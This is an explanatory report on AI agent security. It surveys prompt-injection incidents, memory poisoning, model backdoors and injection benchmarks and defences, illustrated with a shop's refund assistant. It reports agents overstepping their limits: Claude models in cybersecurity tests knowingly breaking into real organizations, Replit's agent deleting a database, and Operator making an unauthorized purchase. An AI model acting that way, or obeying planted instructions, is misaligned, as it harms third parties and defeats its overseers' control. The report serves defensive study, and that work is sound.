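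In April, the security company LayerX showed that other extensions could give Claude for Chrome any instruction. Anthropic had already responded in May by limiting them to the nine fixed tasks. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, this repair "changed what could be asked, but not who could ask it".

Manifold reported its two findings on 21 May. Anthropic closed one report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, and the other because only the extension could change the setting. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version released on 7 July, eight versions after the one Manifold had tested, and found both flaws still there. Anthropic had not patched either by 14 July.

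Another of the July attacks planted text in the notes that an agent saves between tasks. Callahan reports in *MemGhost Attack Turns Agent Memory Into a Permanent Backdoor* that a single e-mail did this 87.5% of the time in the researchers' tests, and that every defence they tried failed. The headline's claim that "nothing stops it" goes further than the tests, which didn't cover, for instance, an agent that isn't permitted to write to its memory while reading mail. This attack gives the refund shop a reason to keep its assistant from saving notes while handling a complaint.

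### When a trusted tool supplies the instructions

In the most recent case, the unwanted instructions came from the tool's supplier. Alibaba Cloud rents out servers and databases, which customers and their agents can manage with its official command-line tool. An agent that runs the tool on a developer's computer can often also read the developer's files and settings.

In early December 2026, a developer reported that ordinary queries had begun to return error messages addressed to the AI agent. The messages contained requests for information that the queries didn't need. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the user's login name and network address, the location of the project's code, the agent's model, and the agent's task and instructions.

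The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did. Alibaba Cloud hasn't disclosed whether it received any data. It described the messages as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It promised to use such measures only when it has conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts.

The company blamed a high rate of requests, but that doesn't explain why the developer got the same reply to a single request, as long as the request was labelled as coming from the official tool. Another user couldn't reproduce this. The developer had also checked that the server's certificate was valid, but a certificate only confirms who sent a message, not whether an agent can safely follow it.

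Suppliers also change their tools after customers have approved them. PromptArmor, a security company, tracked the connectors that link Claude and ChatGPT to outside services. In late May, the connector from ZoomInfo, a business data company, began adding instructions for the model. In June, one connector that could previously only read data gained permission to write it, and another added 122 tools in a day. PromptArmor's list records changes rather than attacks, but such changes can quickly make an approval out of date.

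A supplier's model can carry hidden behavior too. In July 2026, the researcher Katie Paxton-Fear used ten malicious examples to train an open-weight model to run an attacker's code. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) puts the cost at under $100. This was also a demonstration, but the risk applies to anyone who downloads a model from a public collection without knowing who altered it.

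### Attempts seen and losses confirmed

In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint each published an analysis of hidden instructions on public web pages. A page with such instructions is evidence of an attempted attack, but to confirm a loss, someone would also have to show that an agent read the page, followed the instructions and caused harm.

Some of the clearest evidence of attempts to manipulate assistants used by the public comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) described links that open an AI assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember something. Companies used them to try to make assistants favour their products in later answers. Most major assistants accepted such links at the time. Automation Switch reports that Microsoft counted 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days. The count doesn't show how many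 people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone bought a worse product as a result.

Reports of criminal activity have become more frequent since the summer. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents through indirect prompt injection, which is evidence of preparation. In September, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) described an investigation into a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. If the allegation is right, the breach exposed real people's data, but the attacker used the agent as a tool, so the case is little evidence of the risk that someone will hijack a company's own agent.

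A study by Dragos, an industrial security company, confirmed misuse that caused no loss. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that third parties opened the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos found signs of intrusions at providers and of middlemen reading customers' prompts without permission. An agent sends its whole context to a model provider on every round, so a secret in the context can leak this way even if the agent works as intended.

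None of these cases is a confirmed theft by a criminal who used planted text to take over a deployed agent. Such thefts may have happened without anyone noticing or publicly reporting them.

### Harm without an attacker

Agents have also done damage while trying to complete their assigned tasks. In 2025, a programming agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, and OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, made a purchase its user hadn't authorized. Both agents had the permissions they needed to do something their users didn't want, and neither incident required malicious text.

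*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which a programming assistant couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant responded by reading all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share and that often include passwords, and then exposed live passwords. The report has a link to NordLayer, a security vendor, so it is weaker evidence than an account from the affected company.

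The best documented case comes from Anthropic's tests. The agents weren't serving customers, but they harmed real organizations. Anthropic had hired an outside company, Irregular, to help test whether Claude models could break into simulated computer systems. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

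Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 looked for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognized that the system was real and continued anyway.
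- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it remained for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials taken from a security company to go further into that company's systems. It had considered that the internet might be real and then talked itself out of the idea.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

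The earliest incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it reviewed old transcripts after a similar incident at OpenAI. In that incident, models under test had broken into the AI company Hugging Face (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. When it published its report, it planned to expand its monitoring and check its suppliers more closely, and it was discussing an outside review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic attributes the incidents mostly to faulty test arrangements. It points out that only the newest model stopped, but acknowledges that three incidents with different tasks can't establish that newer models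 are safer. Anthropic believes the filters and monitoring in its public products would have blocked the attacks, but the models ran without them, so the incidents didn't test this.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the agent could reach | What set it off | How data left, or could have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | E-mails, chats and files | An outsider's e-mail | A web address that the employee's software contacted |
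| Rogue ChatGPT agent | Accounts the employee had connected | A malicious link | E-mail |
| Claude for Chrome | Mail, a document and a calendar | Another browser extension | Not demonstrated |
| Alibaba Cloud | The developer's computer and cloud services | A reply from an official tool | A web address given in the reply |
| Anthropic's tests | The open internet | A false belief about the test | The same internet connection |

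The first, second and fourth rows fit Willison's lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The other two show why a developer should check for more than that combination. Claude for Chrome could start reading private data without any planted text, and Anthropic's models had no private data at the outset. In every row, the harm an agent could do depended on access it already had. Repairs usually closed the route an attacker had used but left that access in place, so a later flaw could expose the same data.

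### Why published cases can't give a rate

Published cases don't show how often agents cause harm, because they include neither the number of harmful runs nor the total number of runs. Researchers tend to examine popular products, and companies choose what to disclose. Victims may not know that anything has happened, as two of the organizations in Anthropic's case did not.

Lists of incidents also mix demonstrations with actual harm. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) gives data theft as the reason for counting SearchLeak, as if the flaw had directly caused harm, but only a demonstration is known. Totals from such lists therefore include some harms that never occurred and miss others that nobody reported.

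Even the few sources that report totals measure different things. Anthropic found unauthorized access in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, but its total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, whether or not it tried. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute saw unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about one in 12. Best Practice AI (2026) cites a survey that counts companies instead of runs. Half of the 157 companies surveyed had released an agent or other language-model feature that passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers. The shop cannot use any of these figures to estimate how often its refund assistant will pay the wrong person.

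## Testing an agent's resistance to prompt injection

The shop can measure its refund assistant's resistance to prompt injection by planting test attacks in copies of its own order records, policies and e-mails, and counting how often the assistant follows them. Several public benchmarks work the same way.

### Three numbers that belong together

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, defined three measures:

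- The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.
- Utility without attack is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task and does nothing harmful on the side.

The attack success rate means little on its own, because an agent that refuses every request gets a perfect 0%. The table shows invented results for four versions of the refund assistant.

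| Version | Attack success rate | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Has no protection | 40% | 92% | 50% |
| Stops at any suspicious text | 1% | 90% | 5% |
| Ignores planted instructions and carries on | 1% | 90% | 88% |

The last two versions have the same first two numbers but differ in the third. The version that stops lets anyone who can write a courier's note block a customer's refund, which is itself an attack.

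### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo simulates four environments: an office with e-mail, calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. Each contains invented data that the agent reads and changes through tools. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill stored in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The test software inserts the attack text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an e-mail.

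Each user task is paired with each injection task in the same environment. The banking environment has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 cases. The first version had 629 cases across all four environments, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now more than 900. Running the user tasks with no planted text measures the agent's utility when it is not under attack.

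After each run, code inspects the environment and checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it met the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an instruction that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

These checks are all-or-nothing, so they can miss partial harm. One attack in the travel environment required the agent to book an expensive hotel and e-mail the user's personal information to the attacker. The attack had a success rate of 0%, even though the agent often did one of the two.

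An attack can also fail because the agent isn't able to do the injected task. AgentDojo therefore runs each injection task as an ordinary user request as well. If the agent can't complete that request, a failed attack isn't evidence of resistance. Weaker models' limited ability probably helps explain why more capable models tended to be easier to attack in the 2024 tests.

### What other benchmarks test

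InjecAgent gives the model a single tool result containing a planted instruction, in a simulated exchange. It is simpler to run than AgentDojo, but it doesn't test whether the agent can plan and finish a task while under attack.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker more control. In most of its tests, the attacker runs a whole MCP server and so chooses its tools' names, descriptions, arguments and results. The benchmark combines 65 user tasks, 6 attack goals and 405 malicious tools into 2,000 attack instances of 12 types, and runs real tools instead of simulated ones. The table shows six of the ten models tested, all from 2024 or 2025.

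| Model | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.9% | 86.4% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 72.0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.5% | 73.9% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | 37.2% | 84.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.3% | 32.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 34.1% | 27.4% |

The four models with the lowest attack success rates, including two not shown here, completed only 32% to 37% of user tasks under attack. The attacks probably failed as much because these models use tools poorly as because they are cautious.

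The combined score, which Zhang and colleagues call net resilient performance, is

N = U · (1 − A)

where U is utility under attack and A is the attack success rate. It penalizes an agent that refuses everything, but it also lets usefulness make up for danger. DeepSeek-V3.1 scores higher than Llama 3.1 8B although three times as many attacks succeeded against it. A shop that loses money with every successful attack should look at the two numbers separately.

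The average also hides large differences between attack types. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 98.75% of the time when a tool's schema included an argument the tool didn't need, but only 0.33% of the time when a tool's result was disguised as a message from the user. The first kind may do little damage, since the unneeded argument in Zhang and colleagues' example is just the name of the agent's model. Their utility figure is also generous, because it counts a user task as complete if the agent called the necessary tools, whether or not it did the task properly.

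*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers of several of the models helped design and sponsor the competition, but so did Britain's AI Security Institute, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

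In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's reply also concealed it from the user, which lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also met the conditions on the reply, which gives the published 8.5%. A shop would care more about the 16%, because a wrong refund costs it the same whether or not the assistant mentions it. However, participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which gave them more information than most real attackers have.

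Dziemian and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between a model's general ability and attack success (r = −0.31), but it was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable models were easier to attack. A developer therefore can't infer a model's resistance to prompt injection from its scores on other tests.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

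A static test uses a fixed set of attack texts. It takes little effort to run, so the shop can repeat it as a regression test after every change to the assistant. But a defence may have learned to recognize those particular texts. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and revises the attack after each failure, as a determined criminal would.

Defences can perform much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two mainly against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence that had let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks let through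 96% of the adaptive ones, and even the most resistant defence failed against 71% of adaptive attacks.

Attacks on one defence succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its design. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while human participants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend using human testers and telling them about every defence in place.

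These rates don't predict how often everyday attacks will work. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They also tested most defences one at a time, and they acknowledge that a filter can still stop careless attackers. Their results do mean that a low attack success rate on a static test is weak evidence that a defence will stop someone who keeps trying. A low rate on an adaptive test is better evidence, though it shows only that those particular attackers failed.

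An adaptive test is harder to repeat exactly, so the cause of a change in the result is easy to misread. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method, from a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time. If the shop switched models and rewrote its tool descriptions in the same week, a single before-and-after test couldn't separate the two effects.

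### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

An attacker needs to succeed only once, so the pass@k formula applies. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
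| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Cutting the attack success rate from 1% to 0.1% is an improvement, but an attacker can cancel it by making ten times as many attempts, and sending a thousand e-mails costs almost nothing.

Attempts are often not independent, so the true chance of success can be much lower or higher than the formula gives. Suppose one attack text in a hundred always works and the rest never do, so the average success rate is 1%. Someone who sends the same randomly chosen text a hundred times has a 1% chance of succeeding, while someone who sends a hundred different texts has about a 63% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better. If the shop blocks a sender after three suspicious messages, the attacker may never get a hundred attempts.

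An attack's success also depends on the task. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. If they had spread these evenly over the 37 scenarios in the main results, and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 7 scenarios would have had no successful attacks. In fact, 24 had none. The uneven spread of attempts accounts for some of the difference, but the risk was probably concentrated in certain scenarios. A developer who reports success rates by scenario can see where to restrict the agent first.

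An attacker can reuse an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. The average success rate of 0.5% therefore greatly underestimates the risk from an attack already known to work. If someone finds a note that makes the refund assistant pay invalid claims, the shop should expect to see that note in many orders.

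### When the agent should act on what it reads

The refund assistant has to follow some instructions in the text it retrieves, so it cannot use the easiest defense against planted ones, which is to ignore everything that looks like an instruction. The policy requires it to request a photograph for claims above $100, and it needs the delivery date in the order record to determine whether a claim has expired.

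*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such jobs context-dependent tasks. It reviews 78 papers on attacks and defences and examines five benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent. None of the five benchmarks included context-dependent tasks, and 34 of the 41 defences reviewed couldn't handle them. A defence that cuts the agent off from legitimate instructions can therefore score well on both security and utility but fail in ordinary use.

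Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, to fill this gap. Its tasks require the agent to use what it reads to choose a tool, fill in an argument, follow an if-then rule or make a calculation, or to follow instructions in a document because the user told it to. The attacks on each task corrupt the decision that the task requires. For instance, a false delivery date could make the refund assistant pay an expired claim without any planted command.

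The strongest of the eight defences tested with this benchmark stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorized tool. They were much less effective against attacks that changed an argument, a condition or a calculation, because the resulting tool call looked legitimate. One of them also reduced the agent's utility to below 30% even without an attack. All these tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents, but the gap in the older benchmarks doesn't depend on the model.

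Another newer benchmark, AgentDyn, covers this kind of work. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it includes helpful instructions from third parties and longer tasks in settings such as shopping and GitHub.

The shop already has a test that requires the assistant to ask for a photograph of the $140 coffee machine. It can add a version in which a courier's note tells the assistant that this order needs no photograph. The assistant passes if it asks for one anyway. An assistant that ignores all retrieved instructions fails the original test, and one that obeys them all fails the new version.

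### Results for newer models

AI companies publish some injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), the same system card shows that adaptive attacks on programming tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 more resistant than Sonnet 4.6. A commentary on the next system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, describes a further improvement.

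OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. If the second figure is the share of attacks the model resisted, about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded.

Groups outside Google have also tested its models. Of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, covers the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on that model. That could mean Gemini 4 Carbon is unusually resistant, or that the other benchmarks are too easy for it.

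The figures of 0.41% for Anthropic's model and 2.87% for OpenAI's are not directly comparable, because the two companies used different tasks and different attacks. Results also depend on what the attacker knows, even within one test. In AgentDojo, wrong guesses about the user's name or the model's name cut the attack success rate from about 46% to 23%.

The meaning of an attack success rate also depends on its denominator. Anthropic's programming test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, then 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far more resistant. In the competition, the 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the attempts that participants submitted for judging.

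Laboratories can also differ in what they count as success, and in whether they test the model alone or with the filters that protect the finished product. Comparing models from the same laboratory is more informative, if the test stayed the same. The drop from 2.09% to 0.41% is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic's newer model resists attacks on programming tasks better than its older one. To choose between companies, the shop should run its own attacks, with the same number of attempts against each model, and compare all three numbers.

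## Training and filtering against prompt injection

Suppose a courier note planted in an order record tells the refund assistant that a claim for a broken $140 coffee machine needs no photograph. The attack fails if the model recognizes that a courier has no authority over refunds, if a filter removes the note before the model reads it, or if a second model blocks the refund. Each defence depends on a model judging text correctly, so each sometimes fails.

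| Defence | What it reads | What it changes | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text | Nothing, since code marks everything | The model's input | A few tokens | The model obeys the marked text anyway |
| Training on ranked instructions | The whole context | The model itself | Training, and slightly worse ordinary replies | An unfamiliar attack gets through |
| Scanning for attacks | Each message or tool result | Blocks the text or adds a warning | An extra model run, and false alarms | The attack looks like ordinary business text |
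| Rewriting | The task and what enters or leaves a tool | Deletes or rewords parts of it | An extra model run per tool call | It deletes something the task needs |
| Checking actions | The user's request and the proposed tool call | Blocks the call | An extra model run per action | A harmful call resembles what the user asked for |

### Marking outside text

The simplest defence, often called spotlighting, puts special characters around outside text to help the model distinguish it from instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and a fixed attack.

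| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Marking outside text | 41.7% | 71.7% | 55.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.8% | 85.5% | 67.3% |
| Injection classifier | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
| Filter on tool inputs | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Filter on tool results | 0.02% | 67.7% | 69.2% |
| Both filters | 0.0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

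Marking lowered the attack success rate by only 16 percentage points. The planted text is still in the model's input and, as Ye and colleagues found, a text's style can influence the model more than its label does. Repeating the user's request after each tool result worked better and didn't reduce utility. Neither method helped on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench.

Marks can also damage data. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the software added marks to a file's number, 3, and the agent then tried to write to a file that didn't exist. Developers should therefore leave order numbers and other identifiers unmarked.

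### Training models to rank instructions

A developer can't retrain most commercial models, but their providers can train them to give some sources priority. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule precisely. Start with all possible replies and go down the ranks. If Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of replies still allowed and Cᵢ is the set that would satisfy the next source, then

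Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

The shop's rules require a photograph of the coffee machine, but the courier's note waives it. The model can't follow both, so it should ignore the note. Taken literally, though, the priority rule lets the model follow a planted instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-priority one. For example, it could follow a note asking for a copy of the customer's e-mail, unless the shop's instructions specify who may receive e-mail.

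Training a model to follow this ranking can go wrong in three ways. The model may fail because the instructions are hard, not because it ranked them wrongly. A second model acting as judge may reward the wrong replies. The model being trained may also learn to refuse everything that looks risky. Guo and colleagues therefore used simple instructions, such as never revealing a PIN, and graded replies with code. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusals as failures. During training, an attacker model wrote the conflicting message, tried it on the current version of the model and revised it.

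Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way. Its average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections, its score rose from 44% to 100%, but on an outside benchmark it rose only from 88% to 91%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts. These attackers broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%. The tasks resembled the training tasks and didn't involve tools, so 11.7% is probably too low for an agent handling refunds.

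The training made ordinary replies slightly worse. Graders preferred the model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model 71% of the time before the training and 66% after. When Guo and colleagues left out the harmless requests, a measure of helpfulness in sensitive conversations fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure that a developer can look for in transcripts: the model overlooks an instruction, ranks the instructions wrongly, or reasons correctly but still gives the wrong reply. OpenAI has since built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, into the training of its production models. OpenAI credits GPT-Red with a sixfold cut in failures on the company's hardest test of direct injection, but this result is weaker evidence about how well the models resist text planted in tool results.

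### Scanning for attacks, and the cost of false alarms

A classifier can scan each customer message or tool result before the agent reads it. The one that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested stopped most attacks on AgentDojo but halved the agent's utility. When they added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, the classifier stopped all of them, but the agent completed only 6.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 51.7% without it.

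Even a much better filter would raise many false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious messages but flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million messages, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and flag 9,999 harmless messages. That is about 100 false alarms for each attack caught, so a flagged message has only about a 1% chance of being malicious. To raise just one false alarm per attack caught, the filter could flag only about one harmless message in 10,000.

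If the shop receives 1,000 messages a day, the filter raises about ten false alarms a day and catches an attack about every ten days. An employee could check the flagged messages, but after a hundred false alarms might approve the next one without reading it. If the software rejected flagged messages automatically, about ten honest customers a day would get no help. During a wave of attacks in which one message in 100 is malicious, the same filter raises only one false alarm per attack.

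Agents also read several texts per task. With a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, an agent that reads 20 harmless tool results has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, so the response to an alarm matters. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a scanner that adds a warning to a suspicious tool result and still passes it on. A false alarm then does little harm, but the agent may ignore a correct warning.

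OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people, and that scanners usually miss them. Detecting such an attack is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, an attacker might pose as a courier and write that the customer has already supplied a photograph. That message contains no command and nothing that looks suspicious.

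### Filtering what goes into and comes out of tools

Bhagwatkar and colleagues placed two filters between the agent and its tools, each a language model with its own instructions. The Minimizer reads the user's task, the tool's description and the proposed arguments, and removes private details the tool doesn't need. The Sanitizer reads the task, the call and the tool's result, and removes anything that looks like a planted instruction. The developer doesn't have to retrain or redesign the agent, but each tool call can require two more model runs.

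The Sanitizer alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to almost zero. Adding the Minimizer blocked hardly any more attacks and lowered utility, because it sometimes removed details that the task required. On τ-bench, the Sanitizer reduced attack success from 56.1% to zero, and ordinary utility rose from 51.7% to 59.1%. On InjecAgent, the success rate of basic attacks fell from 8.3% to 0.3%. Attack success was still 16.3% on Agent Security Bench, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute largely to scoring that counts any use of an attacker's tool as a success, even if the tool does something harmless.

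They conclude that a simple filter can do this well partly because the benchmarks are weak. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information that the task needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. Other tasks are marked as failed if the agent sends an extra message along with the right one. Correcting these faults raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. Agent Security Bench forces attackers' tools into the agent's selection, and attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3% when the agent could choose its own tools. InjecAgent doesn't measure utility.

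Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend testing new defences on their corrected version of AgentDojo, using stronger and more varied attacks, and comparing the results with the Sanitizer as a baseline. They got past the Sanitizer in one travel task by disguising the planted text. The near-zero attack success rates therefore apply to the fixed attacks in these benchmarks, not to an attacker who adapts to the Sanitizer.

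Before using such a filter, the shop should run its ordinary photograph test with the filter on. If the filter deleted "ask for a photograph" from the policy, it would cause the error the attacker wanted.

### Checking the proposed action

A checker compares the agent's next action with the user's request. In Claude Code's auto mode, the checker reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out tool results, which may contain planted text, and the agent's explanations, which might lead the checker to approve a bad action. A fast first pass flags any doubtful action, and a slower second pass reviews only the flagged ones. On 10,000 real tool calls, the first pass wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two passes together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

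The second pass also lets more dangerous actions through. The full check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer results from a study with 1,053 paid testers. The checker blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers, who were approving one command after another, blocked 13.6%. After improvements, the checker missed 7% of the attacks devised by the safety organization Apollo Research, down from 12%.

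In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no checker, so the test is weak evidence of how much the checker adds. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a researcher later got an attack past auto mode in three of five runs.

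In the shop example, such a checker could stop the assistant from e-mailing order details to a stranger, because no customer asked for that. It would help much less against a false delivery date that triggers a refund, because the customer did ask for a refund. To detect the false date, the checker would have to read the order record, and then planted text could influence it too.

### Six causes of failure

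Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, sort published defences into six techniques. Four rely mainly on a model's judgement: detection, prompt engineering (which includes marking), fine-tuning and checks while the agent runs. The other two are redesigning the agent and enforcing fixed policies. They also classify defences by when they act, whether they need access to the model's internals, whether their decisions follow fixed rules or probabilities, and whether they need human help.

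Ji and colleagues then tested examples of each technique and read the logs of successful attacks. They found six root causes:

| Root cause | How it might affect the shop |
|---|---|
| Loose control over which tool the agent uses | It picks an attacker's tool that resembles the right one |
| Loose control over a tool's arguments | It uses the refund tool correctly but for the wrong order |
| Incomplete isolation | Planted text reaches a protected model through an error message |
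| Misjudgement by a checking model | The checker treats a harmful e-mail as a useful step |
| Gaps in the policy | A rule permits the e-mail tool without restricting the recipient |
| Poor generalization from training | A model trained to resist attacks in documents obeys one in a tool result |

Task Shield checks whether instructions and tool calls serve the user's task. With GPT-4o and fixed attacks, it reduced the average attack success rate from 23.7% without a defence to 0.4%, compared with 9.1% for a detector. It used about 62 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and took 3.5 times as long. It also raised false alarms on up to 75% of ordinary tasks, depending on the environment, but the agent's utility didn't fall. Task Shield responds to an alarm by steering the agent back to the task instead of stopping it, so false alarms use extra tokens but rarely make the task fail.

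Attacks that Ji and colleagues designed around these causes succeeded about two to five times as often as the standard ones, but still in fewer than 6% of cases in the large tests. One kind of attack used a single planted text to address the agent and its checker separately, so a checker that reads the same text as the agent may fail too.

### Combining several layers

If a scanner misses 20% of attacks and an action checker misses 10%, only 2% get past both, provided their errors are independent. If the scanner also misses every attack that the checker misses, 10% get past both. Anthropic argues that its two layers reinforce each other because the checker never reads the text that misled the agent.

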